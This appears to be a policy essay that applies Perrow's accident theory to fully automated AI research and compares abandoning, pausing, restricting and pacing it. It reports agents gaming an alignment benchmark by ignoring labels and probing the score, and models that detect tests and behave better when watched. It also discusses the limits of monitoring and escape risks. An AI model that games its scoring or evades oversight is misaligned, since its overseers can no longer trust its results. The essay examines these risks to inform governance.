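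SUBSAFE, a United States Navy programme that protects submarines from flooding, was the only organisation Leveson and colleagues found that clearly put safety above everything else. In 45 years, the navy had lost no submarine in the programme to hull failure. But SUBSAFE deals with one hazard, and the navy can't go bankrupt. An AI company might find it easier to do something similar for a single hazard, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company, than for everything that could go wrong in its research.

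Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) quotes his summary of the disagreement: one school believes good organisation can make even extremely hazardous technologies extremely safe, and the other believes serious accidents are inevitable. The armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful, so they were a fair test of the optimistic view. Sagan found that training was ineffective and that units often failed to learn from accidents, partly because they were protecting their own interests. He blamed "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

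Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could show either that the United States was lucky or that its defences were robust. Sagan himself wrote that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected. His work is strong evidence that serious, well-funded organisations do not reliably learn from their mistakes, but weaker evidence that one of those mistakes would eventually have caused a catastrophe.

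### What made air traffic control safer

Other critics think that Perrow's theory is too vague to show that any system is beyond repair. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that its concepts are ill-defined and that it applies to only a very small category of accidents. He also finds high reliability theory problematic, in *Issues in safety science*. Perrow conceded part of the criticism in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, where he said he might have judged the complexity and coupling of some industries partly from how often they had system accidents. If so, using the chart to explain those industries' accidents would be circular. He later welcomed a study of petroleum and chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling more directly and, in his view, supported his theory.

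Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but they attribute them to particular designs, which engineers can change, rather than to whole industries. Perrow himself mentioned reports that Canadian reactors were safer and more forgiving than American ones, though much less efficient. Leveson and colleagues also say that he focused too much on redundancy, which they consider one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. It is usually better to remove the hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts so that failures cannot spread.

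Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart. They also divide the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, with strict limits on what passes between them. This gives people time to correct a mistake, whatever it is, so designers do not have to foresee every accident. That is a good answer to Perrow's claim that safeguards work only against failures someone has foreseen.

It also has drawbacks. Air traffic control had changed little in the thirty years before Leveson and colleagues wrote, and they thought this stability had prevented it from handling more traffic. People are also tempted to use up a safety margin. Perrow found that technical improvements in shipping had increased the pressure to go faster without reducing the harm to society. In 1967, the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a short cut through the Isles of Scilly to save about six hours, because missing the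 tide would have meant waiting five days. The passage was easy in good weather, but he had left himself no time to recover from a mistake. He was going at full speed when fishing boats delayed his turn until it was too late, and the ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

Someone who says that engineers cannot remove a danger may mean that removing it is not yet possible, would cost too much, or is impossible in principle. These claims support different policies.

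If engineers cannot remove the danger yet, that is a reason to pause until they can. Abandoning a technology means giving it up with no plan to resume, which needs a stronger justification. Showing that the danger cannot be removed even in principle would be enough, but this is extremely hard to prove, and Perrow did not claim it consistently. In *Accidents, Normal*, he allowed that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. A decade later, after Fukushima, he wrote that no amount of effort could make some systems safe.

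Advocates of abandonment need to show that any sufficiently safe redesign would destroy most of what makes the technology worth having, and give a reason to think this will remain true. They don't need to show that the danger is impossible to remove. Perrow's account of American reactors comes close to describing such a case. The navy's original reactors were small and fairly safe, but power companies enlarged the design to make electricity more cheaply, and he thought this had made it unsafe.

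If a slower or more closely supervised version of a technology keeps most of the benefits, the argument applies only to the dangerous version. The main benefit at stake in automated AI research is speed, so how much society would have to give up depends largely on how much speed a company would lose by making its pipeline less complex and less tightly coupled.

### Four changes to the pipeline

In an article for the Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management, Perrow recommended breaking complex systems into units connected by monitored links. He also wanted designers to include safety measures from the start, because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents. Similarly, in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) thought faulty code was most dangerous in integrated rather than modular systems.

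The table applies this thinking to a fully automated pipeline. Perrow did not discuss AI research, so the four changes are inferences from his general advice.

| Change | What it would loosen | Cost in speed | Still fully automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waiting period before each new model starts work | Coupling, because reviewers get time to find an error before the next model inherits it | Small if models take months to build, very large if they take hours | Yes, if the wait ends automatically |
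| Human approval of each successor | Coupling, because work stops until a person acts | Review time limits how fast the pipeline can ever go | No |
| Separate teams that use different models | Complexity, because teams share fewer blind spots and hidden connections | Teams duplicate work and learn from each other more slowly | Yes |
| Limits on the number of agents and the computing power they use | Mainly complexity, because there are fewer interactions and fewer records to review | Fewer experiments | Yes |

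Suppose people need two weeks to diagnose an error, as in the earlier example of the flawed score. If a company builds a new model every three months, waiting two weeks after each one reduces its output from four models a year to about three and a half. If it builds one every eight hours, the same wait reduces its output from 1,095 models a year to about 25. The wait therefore reduces output far more in a fast pipeline, where it is needed most, than in a slow one.

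The delay may be shorter than this, because errors also waste time. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's plan to return people to the Moon and found that pushing for faster development would shorten the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers would have to redo more of their work. It would also make the design much less safe. One spacecraft programme is weak evidence about AI, but an AI company that builds 42 models on an undiagnosed error will probably have to discard most of them.

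Human approval limits speed in a different way, because the review takes just as long when the AI gets faster. Suppose AI takes 20 days to build a model and people take five days to review it. If AI becomes ten times as fast, each generation takes seven days instead of 25, so the pipeline runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if building the model took no time, the pipeline would run only five times as fast. To go faster than that, a company would have to shorten or remove the review.

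Separate teams need real independence. If they all use copies of the company's best model, they will share its blind spots, but if some use a weaker model, those teams will do worse work. Separation can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's July incident. Even if it works, somebody has to be responsible for the safety of the whole, like the coder who had that role in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues.

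Limits on scale might slow research less than expected. If research output depends on the square roots of labour and experiments, as Cotra assumes, cutting the number of agents to a quarter would halve output. Cutting the computing power for experiments to a quarter as well would reduce output to a quarter of its original level.

A company could wait, separate its teams and limit their size without making people necessary to the research. But a wait helps only if somebody finds the errors during it. If AI reviewers share the errors, people have to find them, and the next model has to wait for their decision. The pipeline is then no longer fully automated, although AI may still do nearly all the work. One can therefore accept the case for giving up full automation and still keep most of what automation offers, provided that human approval is more than a formality.

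### Whether human review can keep up

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automated researchers would produce far more work than people could review. He imagines 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, and treats a token, which is a piece of text, as about one word. Together the agents would write nearly a trillion words a day. A thousand people reading 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute would get through about 86 million words a day, averaged over the week, which is roughly what one agent writes. At that rate, they would need more than 27 years to read what all 10,000 agents wrote in one day.

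Lermen expects the gap to grow a hundredfold by 2030, because the world's AI computing power has been doubling every seven months. He adds that reviewers check results less carefully after the first few turn out to be correct.

One reply is that nobody needs to read everything, just as no manager reads every word that employees write. Reviewers can read a random sample, which hardly needs to grow with the total. If 1% of records have a certain fault, reading about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example, whether there are a million records or a billion. But if the fault is in one record in a million, reviewers need to read about three million for the same chance. Sampling should therefore catch widespread problems, such as the flawed score, but will probably miss a single agent that hides a way out of the company's network.

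AI monitors could search for such rare cases. Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy in which monitors that need little compute pass uncertain cases to more capable ones, and people would see only a small fraction. Lermen answers that this requires a trustworthy AI overseer, and that building one is an unsolved problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended. Many monitors also depend on a model's written reasoning, and an automated researcher seeking efficiency might develop models that reason in a form people can't read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

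People could instead base their approval on tests of the finished model. But models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of cases, while measurements of its internal activity suggested awareness of a test in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal of this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

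Lermen also expects automation to speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, because capabilities are easier to score. The best models solved about 20% of the problems in a standard programming test in 2024 and more than 85% by early 2026. No comparable test measures whether a model is honest. Some alignment problems have clear scores, and Anthropic's agents did very well on one of them, but a pipeline that favours measurable progress would probably neglect the rest.

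His calculation shows that people cannot read everything, but reviewers might still make a good decision about each new model from partial evidence. METR's investigators learned a great deal about the July incident in six days, although they read only a small part of the records themselves. But they already knew that something had gone wrong, while someone approving a new model would have to decide whether anything had, perhaps with a competitor waiting to overtake the company.

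### Training models to have the intended aims

All these measures would matter less if developers could reliably train models that do not try to get past safeguards. Such training would be close to what Leveson and colleagues recommend, since it would remove the hazard instead of adding another barrier.

Researchers have made some progress. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test involving fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. These results are encouraging because the training was quite unlike the test.

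Kutasov and colleagues also tried training a model directly on situations like those in the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits. An automated pipeline could easily make this mistake, because raising scores on the tests it already has is the simplest way to show progress.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In a fully automated pipeline, each model would also have to pass the intended aims on to the successor it trained, in situations the original developers might not have considered.

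Developers cannot yet remove the danger by training, but the experiments give no reason to think that doing so is impossible in principle. This supports a pause more clearly than permanent abandonment. The case for abandoning full automation is stronger if safety continues to require human approval, because no redesign could then make a fully automated pipeline safe.

### Shrinking the target

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow put less faith in preventing accidents and more in limiting what they could destroy. *Risky business*, Lewis Branscomb's review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his view that "prevention and mitigation will always fall short". He therefore wanted to "shrink the targets". According to American Scientist, he traced America's vulnerability to concentrations of energy (including explosive and toxic substances), people, and economic and political power.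 A town with a smaller tank of chlorine will suffer less if the tank leaks, whatever the cause.

For AI research, the target is whatever an escaped or stolen model could damage. AI companies could keep research agents off the internet and away from data about dangerous viruses. Electricity companies could disconnect critical controls from outside networks, and firms that make synthetic DNA could check what their customers order. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's lifeboats are useful even if nobody has predicted why the ship will sink, and the same is true of these measures. They would reduce the pipeline's catastrophic potential, and so move it to the left on Perrow's policy chart, although it would remain just as complex and tightly coupled.

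Perrow also wanted to break up concentrations of corporate power, but dividing AI research among many small companies could make matters worse. A smaller reactor contains less radioactive material, whereas a copied model can do the same damage whatever the size of the company it came from. If ten companies each had a 1% yearly chance of letting a dangerous model escape, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10% a year.

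Branscomb doubts that the strategy would work, because it relies on the same companies and regulators whose failures led Perrow to propose it. This problem is serious for measures that AI companies would have to take, but less serious for electricity companies and DNA suppliers, which could protect themselves without slowing any research of their own. They would still have to finish before a pipeline produced a model that could exploit their weaknesses.

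## What would be given up and what could replace it

The case for abandoning a technology depends partly on the cost of the alternatives. Perrow compared nuclear power with coal and solar power, rather than with having no electricity. Similarly, companies without a fully automated pipeline could still keep people in charge of the research, build specialised systems, or make more use of the models they already have. Giving up full automation would mean losing only the benefits it offers beyond these substitutes.

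### The nearest substitutes

The closest substitute keeps nearly all of the automation, but people approve each new model before it starts work on the next. This pipeline could eventually make almost any discovery that a fully automated one could, unless reviewers refused to approve a model they did not understand. It would take longer, though. In the earlier example, people spend five days reviewing each model. If AI needs two days to build one, a new model arrives every seven days with the review and every two days without it. A year's progress at full speed would therefore take three and a half years. The difference would be smaller if a shortage of chips or data slowed both pipelines, and larger if AI became faster still.

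Specialised systems are a narrower substitute. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, but it cannot write code or train a successor. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argues in *Stop!* (2026) that AI can save lives without recursive self-improvement or general superintelligence, and gives AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples. However, AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and many problems in medicine have no comparable dataset.

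Companies could also put more effort into getting existing models more widely used. Ralston thinks society has only begun to use them. IFP suggests that if some automated research proves too dangerous, companies should move chips and staff from it to running models for customers, building new applications and making AI safer. Some benefits might then arrive sooner, because a chip that is training the next model cannot also run an existing one for a hospital.

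| Substitute | Benefits that survive | Benefits that come later or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led research, with AI assisting or doing most steps | Nearly all, including more capable general models | Whatever depends on new models comes later |
| Specialised systems | Progress in fields with plenty of good data | Solutions to problems that need general reasoning or have little data |
| Wider use of existing models | Everything current models can do, perhaps for more people | Anything beyond their abilities |

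A company could use all three substitutes at once, and they have already produced a lot. The OpenAI models that began producing major results in mathematics came from research in which people still set the priorities.

Faster research may also shorten the wait for new drugs less than expected, because the drugs would still have to be tested. Suppose human-led research takes two years to find a drug, and testing takes another eight. Making the research ten times as fast would cut the total wait from 10 years to 8.2, or by 18%. Without that speedup, some patients would still die during the extra 1.8 years.

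### What delay would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die before long without it. The surgery stands for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

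His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

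(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the reward. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

A higher life expectancy is a poor reason to accept such a gamble. Life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56 even with a 96% chance that everyone would die immediately. Few people would choose those odds for themselves, and Perrow objected above all to risks that some people impose on others.

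Delaying a launch is also usually an option. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research reduces the risk while people wait. If the initial risk is low, it is best to launch as soon as possible. If it is higher, the best delay is longer, though usually less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a long wait is unnecessary, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. In the model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it.

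For many settings, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But even a brief pause requires somebody to hold back a finished system, and a pipeline in which each model starts building the next without approval has no obvious point at which to do that.

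Bostrom was writing about superintelligence rather than the approval of experiments, but his figures give a rough upper limit on how many deaths human approval might cause by delaying progress. In the earlier example, approval delays a year's progress by two and a half years. About 155 million people would die in that time, or 2% of the world's population. If the progress would have prevented all those deaths, approval is worth the delay only if it lowers the chance of everyone being killed by at least two percentage points. If the progress would have prevented one death in ten, a reduction of 0.2 points is enough.

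Preventing an accident that kills a million people would not make up for 15 million deaths from delay. If only expected deaths matter, the case for human approval depends on either some chance of a far larger catastrophe or serious doubt about the promised cures. Such doubt is reasonable because nobody has shown that a few years of faster AI research would prevent even one death in ten, and it would save nobody if clinical trials were the bottleneck.

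Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole, including future generations, if they made extinction less likely. Perrow's concern for future generations also lends support to such delays.

### Wildavsky's argument

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case against giving up technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He pointed out that the same technology often causes some harms and prevents others. A vaccine may injure a few recipients and protect many more. A government that bans it because of the injuries also gives up the protection, and the people who die as a result are hard to identify. Wildavsky thought that societies mostly become safer by trying things, correcting their mistakes, and growing rich enough to cope with surprises. He therefore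 opposed requiring proof that something new is safe before anyone tries it.

AI could provide this kind of protection, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do or by designing vaccines. Perrow's chart can reflect this if the lost protection counts as part of the cost of alternatives.

But people need time to learn from a mistake, and they have to survive it. If they take two weeks to understand what went wrong in one trial, a pipeline that finishes a model every eight hours can run another 42 in the meantime. Human approval is closer to what Wildavsky recommended, because people find out what one model does before they try the next. His argument is a good reason to continue AI research, but it doesn't justify removing people from it.

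### Whether safety research needs automation

Some supporters of automation think safety depends on it, because human safety researchers may fall behind if capabilities improve quickly, and only AI could do enough of the work in time. The best-known evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, after two researchers had closed 23%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the experiment, which imitated a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, standing in for the people, labelled examples, such as which of two chatbot answers was better. A larger model then learned from these labels, some of which were wrong. The score was

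(larger model's result − small model's result) ÷ (best possible result − small model's result).

A score of 0 means the larger model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with only correct labels.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared their findings and code. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight-hour days for a week would have worked for 112.

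The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, although they had not developed it for either. Another method worked on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the small model's labels. Others changed a single answer, resubmitted their work and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

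In a later study, Anthropic had Claude try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception, it closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing the results. In a test closer to a real pipeline, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This training closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

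These results depend on the systems whose safety is in question. A model with a hidden aim could write tests that fail to detect it, or train its successor to share it. In the later study, a Claude model checked about 1,600 records of the agents' work for cheating and found attempts in 39. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but it warns that this might not be true of future models.

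This objection is less serious while people can check the results independently. Wen and colleagues understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. But they expect agents to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results. They also chose a problem with a clear score, which most safety problems lack.

Both studies support automating much of safety research, but neither removed people from it. The researchers chose the problems, decided how to score them and looked for cheating, and Anthropic concluded from the first study that "human oversight remains essential". Researchers could do all of this work in a pipeline where people approve each new model. The argument that safety research must be fully automated to keep up with capabilities research is also circular, because it assumes companies will fully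 automate capabilities research. The argument is stronger for a company whose rivals have already done so.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's experience with nuclear power shows how much the choice of substitute matters. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government immediately closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

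Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine learning model on German electricity data from 2010 to 2017 and used it to predict how much each power plant would have produced with and without the reactor closures. They estimated that the phase-out reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year, of which hard coal replaced about 29, imports 10 and gas 8.

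"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" puts the net cost to Germany at $12.2 billion a year. Air pollution from the extra fossil fuels killed about 1,100 people a year, accounting for $8.7 billion of that. The reduction in accident risk and nuclear waste was worth only about $0.2 billion a year.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Valuing each life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million lowers the total to $6.4 billion. A different method, based on readings from pollution monitors near power plants, put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The journal version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group, assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost output and estimates 24,000 deaths altogether.

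Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study's question was too narrow. He said everyone already knew that coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that it was more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have after it gives up fossil fuels. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar energy institute, disputes the claim that coal replaced the reactors. Renewable output rose by 33 terawatt-hours in the first year after the last one closed.

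Renewable energy grew by more than enough to replace the reactors' output, but it could have displaced coal instead if the reactors had stayed open. When Jarvis and colleagues accounted for the possibility that the closures encouraged Germany to build more renewables, their estimate fell only to $10.4 billion.

They also calculated that the closures would have been worth their cost only if Germany had faced at least a 33% chance, over 21 years, of an accident as costly as Fukushima. One estimate they cite gives the whole world a 50% chance of an accident at least that large every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were about as risky as the average, its chance over 21 years was roughly 1% at most. Perrow would have distrusted that figure, and could have added that a German accident might be much worse than Fukushima. But the coal power he had preferred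 killed people every year even without accidents.

The cost of alternatives can also change. Carbon Brief's *Wind and solar power overtake fossil fuels in Germany* reports that wind and solar produced more of Germany's electricity than fossil fuels for the first time in 2025. Germany would probably have saved many lives by closing its coal plants before its reactors.

The effect of restricting fully automated AI research depends on what companies would actually do instead, not just what they could do. Society might lose little if they used their chips for medicine and safety research. But if they kept racing each other and had an employee approve each model after a few minutes, most of the danger would remain and research would be somewhat slower.

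### Mirror life

Germany gave up nuclear power, which had supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Giving up mirror life should mean losing less, because nobody has made it yet. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life generally uses only one. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

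In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. Researchers in many countries have since taken up the question, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, June 2026) reported that some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on research towards mirror organisms. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that such organisms were still hypothetical and that experts widely agreed nobody should make them, but that preventing this was proving difficult. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) described a possible way to detect them.

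Mirror life fits Perrow's category of technologies to abandon very well. The worst-case harm is enormous, and most of the practical benefit does not require a living organism. Mirror-image molecules may make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria.

Deciding where to stop is hard. A mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) would help to manufacture these medicines, but would also be a step towards a mirror cell. Automated AI research has a similar problem, because each approval that a company hands over to AI saves time immediately and none obviously creates something new. AI companies have also already built their work around the earlier steps, whereas no industry depends on mirror bacteria.

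### Where the pipeline belongs on Perrow's chart

The pipeline's positions on the two axes are linked. In the feedback model, a high *r* makes full automation more dangerous, because new capabilities arrive before defences are ready. It also increases what would be lost by giving up full automation, because new medicines might arrive much sooner with it. A low *r* reduces both the danger and the benefit. Changing *r* alone therefore tends to move the pipeline diagonally across the chart, missing the abandonment corner, where the danger is high and little would be lost by switching to an alternative.

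Full automation reaches that corner only if it adds more to the danger than to the benefits. This could easily happen, because slow institutions delay benefits more than they delay accidents. The table shows how its placement changes under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Worst realistic accident | What human approval would cost | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-contained accidents | Damage to computers, and at most hundreds of bystanders killed | Benefits arrive a few months later | Tolerate and improve |
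| Slow benefits | Thousands to millions of bystanders killed, or more | Benefits arrive a few months later, because trials and adoption set the pace | Abandon |
| Fast benefits | Thousands to millions of bystanders killed, or more | Cures for major diseases arrive a decade later | Restrict |

Requiring human approval could delay progress by a decade if research is the bottleneck. In the earlier example, progress that takes four years at full speed would take 14.

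If an accident could kill thousands of bystanders, the pipeline no longer belongs among the technologies to tolerate. Whether society should abandon or restrict it depends on how much would be lost by requiring human approval. People who share Bostrom's hopes will never consider that loss small, since up to five million people die during each month of delay. They would therefore place the pipeline near gene splicing, among the technologies to restrict.

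The assumption of slow benefits seems the most plausible of the three, though not by a wide margin. Full automation could realistically lead to an accident that kills thousands, and people still directed the work that produced the most impressive results so far, including those in safety research. This would put full automation among the technologies to abandon, but not AI research as a whole, because we would lose far more by giving that up. The estimate of what would be lost is the weaker part of this judgement. If human approval, rather than clinical trials, turned out to be delaying major cures by years, full automation would move to the technologies to restrict.

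## How abandonment differs from restriction, pause and pacing

A law might require a person to approve every new AI model before that model helps to build the next one. If the law were permanent, it would mean abandoning the fully automated pipeline, because no company could legally run one, but it would only restrict AI research as a whole, which could continue under supervision. If the government planned to repeal the law once researchers had shown full automation was safe, the law would be a pause. Someone who wants to "stop" may therefore support the same law as someone who wants to "slow down", and may disagree about almost everything else with others who want to stop.

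### Five questions

Five questions help to tell these responses apart. What stops? For how long? What triggers the response, what would lift it, and who decides?

Abandonment stops a technology with no end date and no condition for resuming. A later government could reverse the decision, but nobody has the job of reviewing it, and anyone who wanted to resume would have to argue the case from the beginning. A pause stops the technology until a set date or until it meets a stated condition.

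A restriction allows work in some forms, places or amounts, or at some speeds, but not others. Restrictions often have no end date, though regulators may tighten or relax them as they learn more. Pacing is a restriction on the speed of progress. It doesn't require any work to stop, but someone has to measure progress, which is hard when experts disagree about whether it is already speeding up.

The trigger for a pause matters because a researcher can sincerely support a pause that begins when models reach some dangerous level of ability and oppose one that begins today. A pause "until it is safe" also needs somebody with the authority to decide that it is safe. It may end too early if the companies decide, or never end if any critic can veto the decision.

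### When a pause becomes abandonment

Supporters of a pause and supporters of abandonment can agree about how dangerous a technology is today but disagree about whether waiting will make it safer. A pause makes sense if the danger will shrink in the meantime, because researchers find safer methods or society builds defences. If waiting will not reduce the danger enough to matter, the case is for abandonment. Perrow took roughly this view of American reactors.

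A pause differs from abandonment in degree. Suppose a pause ends when researchers solve a particular safety problem, and they have the same chance of solving it each year. If that chance is 10%, the pause will last ten years on average, and there is a 12% chance that it will still be in force after 20. If the chance is 0.5%, the average is 200 years, and the pause has an 82% chance of lasting more than 40 years, the average remaining lifetime in Bostrom's model. For most people alive today, that would be no different from abandonment. If the chance is zero, the pause never ends, so it is abandonment.

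The terms of a pause can make it impossible to lift. If a pause forbids all fully automated pipelines but can be lifted only with direct evidence that they are safe, nobody can gather that evidence, because doing so requires running one. The rules could allow small trials with weak models and no internet access, but Anthropic's experiments with automated safety research have shown that a method that works on small models may do little for large ones.

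A condition may also be impossible to meet because nobody can trust the tests. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that future experiments will reveal almost nothing about how they would behave without human control. They suspect that today's models may already be the most capable ones for which reassuring results mean anything, and conclude that pacing will not be enough. If this is right, a pause that lasts until tests show the models to be safe will never end if the judges are strict, and will end on false results if they are lenient.

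This argument is strongest against tests of behaviour. Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If such methods improve, researchers will have evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. So a pause has some chance of ending for a good reason, though nobody knows how large that chance is.

A fixed date has the opposite fault, since the pause ends whether or not anyone has made progress.

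### Calls to stop

None of the best-known proposals since 2023 is for abandonment, although several sound like it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, according to Gizmodo. No leading company paused its training as the letter asked.

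In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. According to AFP (2025), the prohibition would last until the technology was reliably safe and controllable and had public support, which makes it a pause. Under the full text, there must be "broad scientific consensus" on safety, so the length of the pause depends heavily on how broad that consensus must be. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Consensus is probably a long way off if no more than 5% of experts may dissent, but it could be fairly close if a third of them may.

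*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how governments could carry out such a prohibition. The institute is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Under the agreement, governments would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Governments would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

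Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. A council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. These conditions are more specific than "until it is safe", and none is obviously impossible. But two governments could agree to lift the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

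The agreement is also meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once it can, governments will have to control how companies run their models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, so this problem has begun.

Despite the title of *Stop!*, Ralston also wants a pause. He asks for clear evidence of safety before anyone attempts recursive self-improvement, and says pausing the most dangerous work would give people time to find out whether and how they could continue safely. Unusually, he leaves the decision to individual researchers, whom he urges to "just walk away". The pause would begin as they resigned one by one, and each would judge when to return.

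### Calls for the option to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so institutions and alignment research could keep up. Gizmodo reports that the company thought slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible.

A month later, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web described the statement as "not a call to stop" in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,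 OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause, only the ability to slow down at some point.

The statement therefore leaves most of the five questions open. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength, because people who disagree about whether or when to slow down can still agree to prepare. One signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another signer from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, promised to fight any permanent pause and feared a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates", meaning conditions for lifting a pause that nobody can meet.

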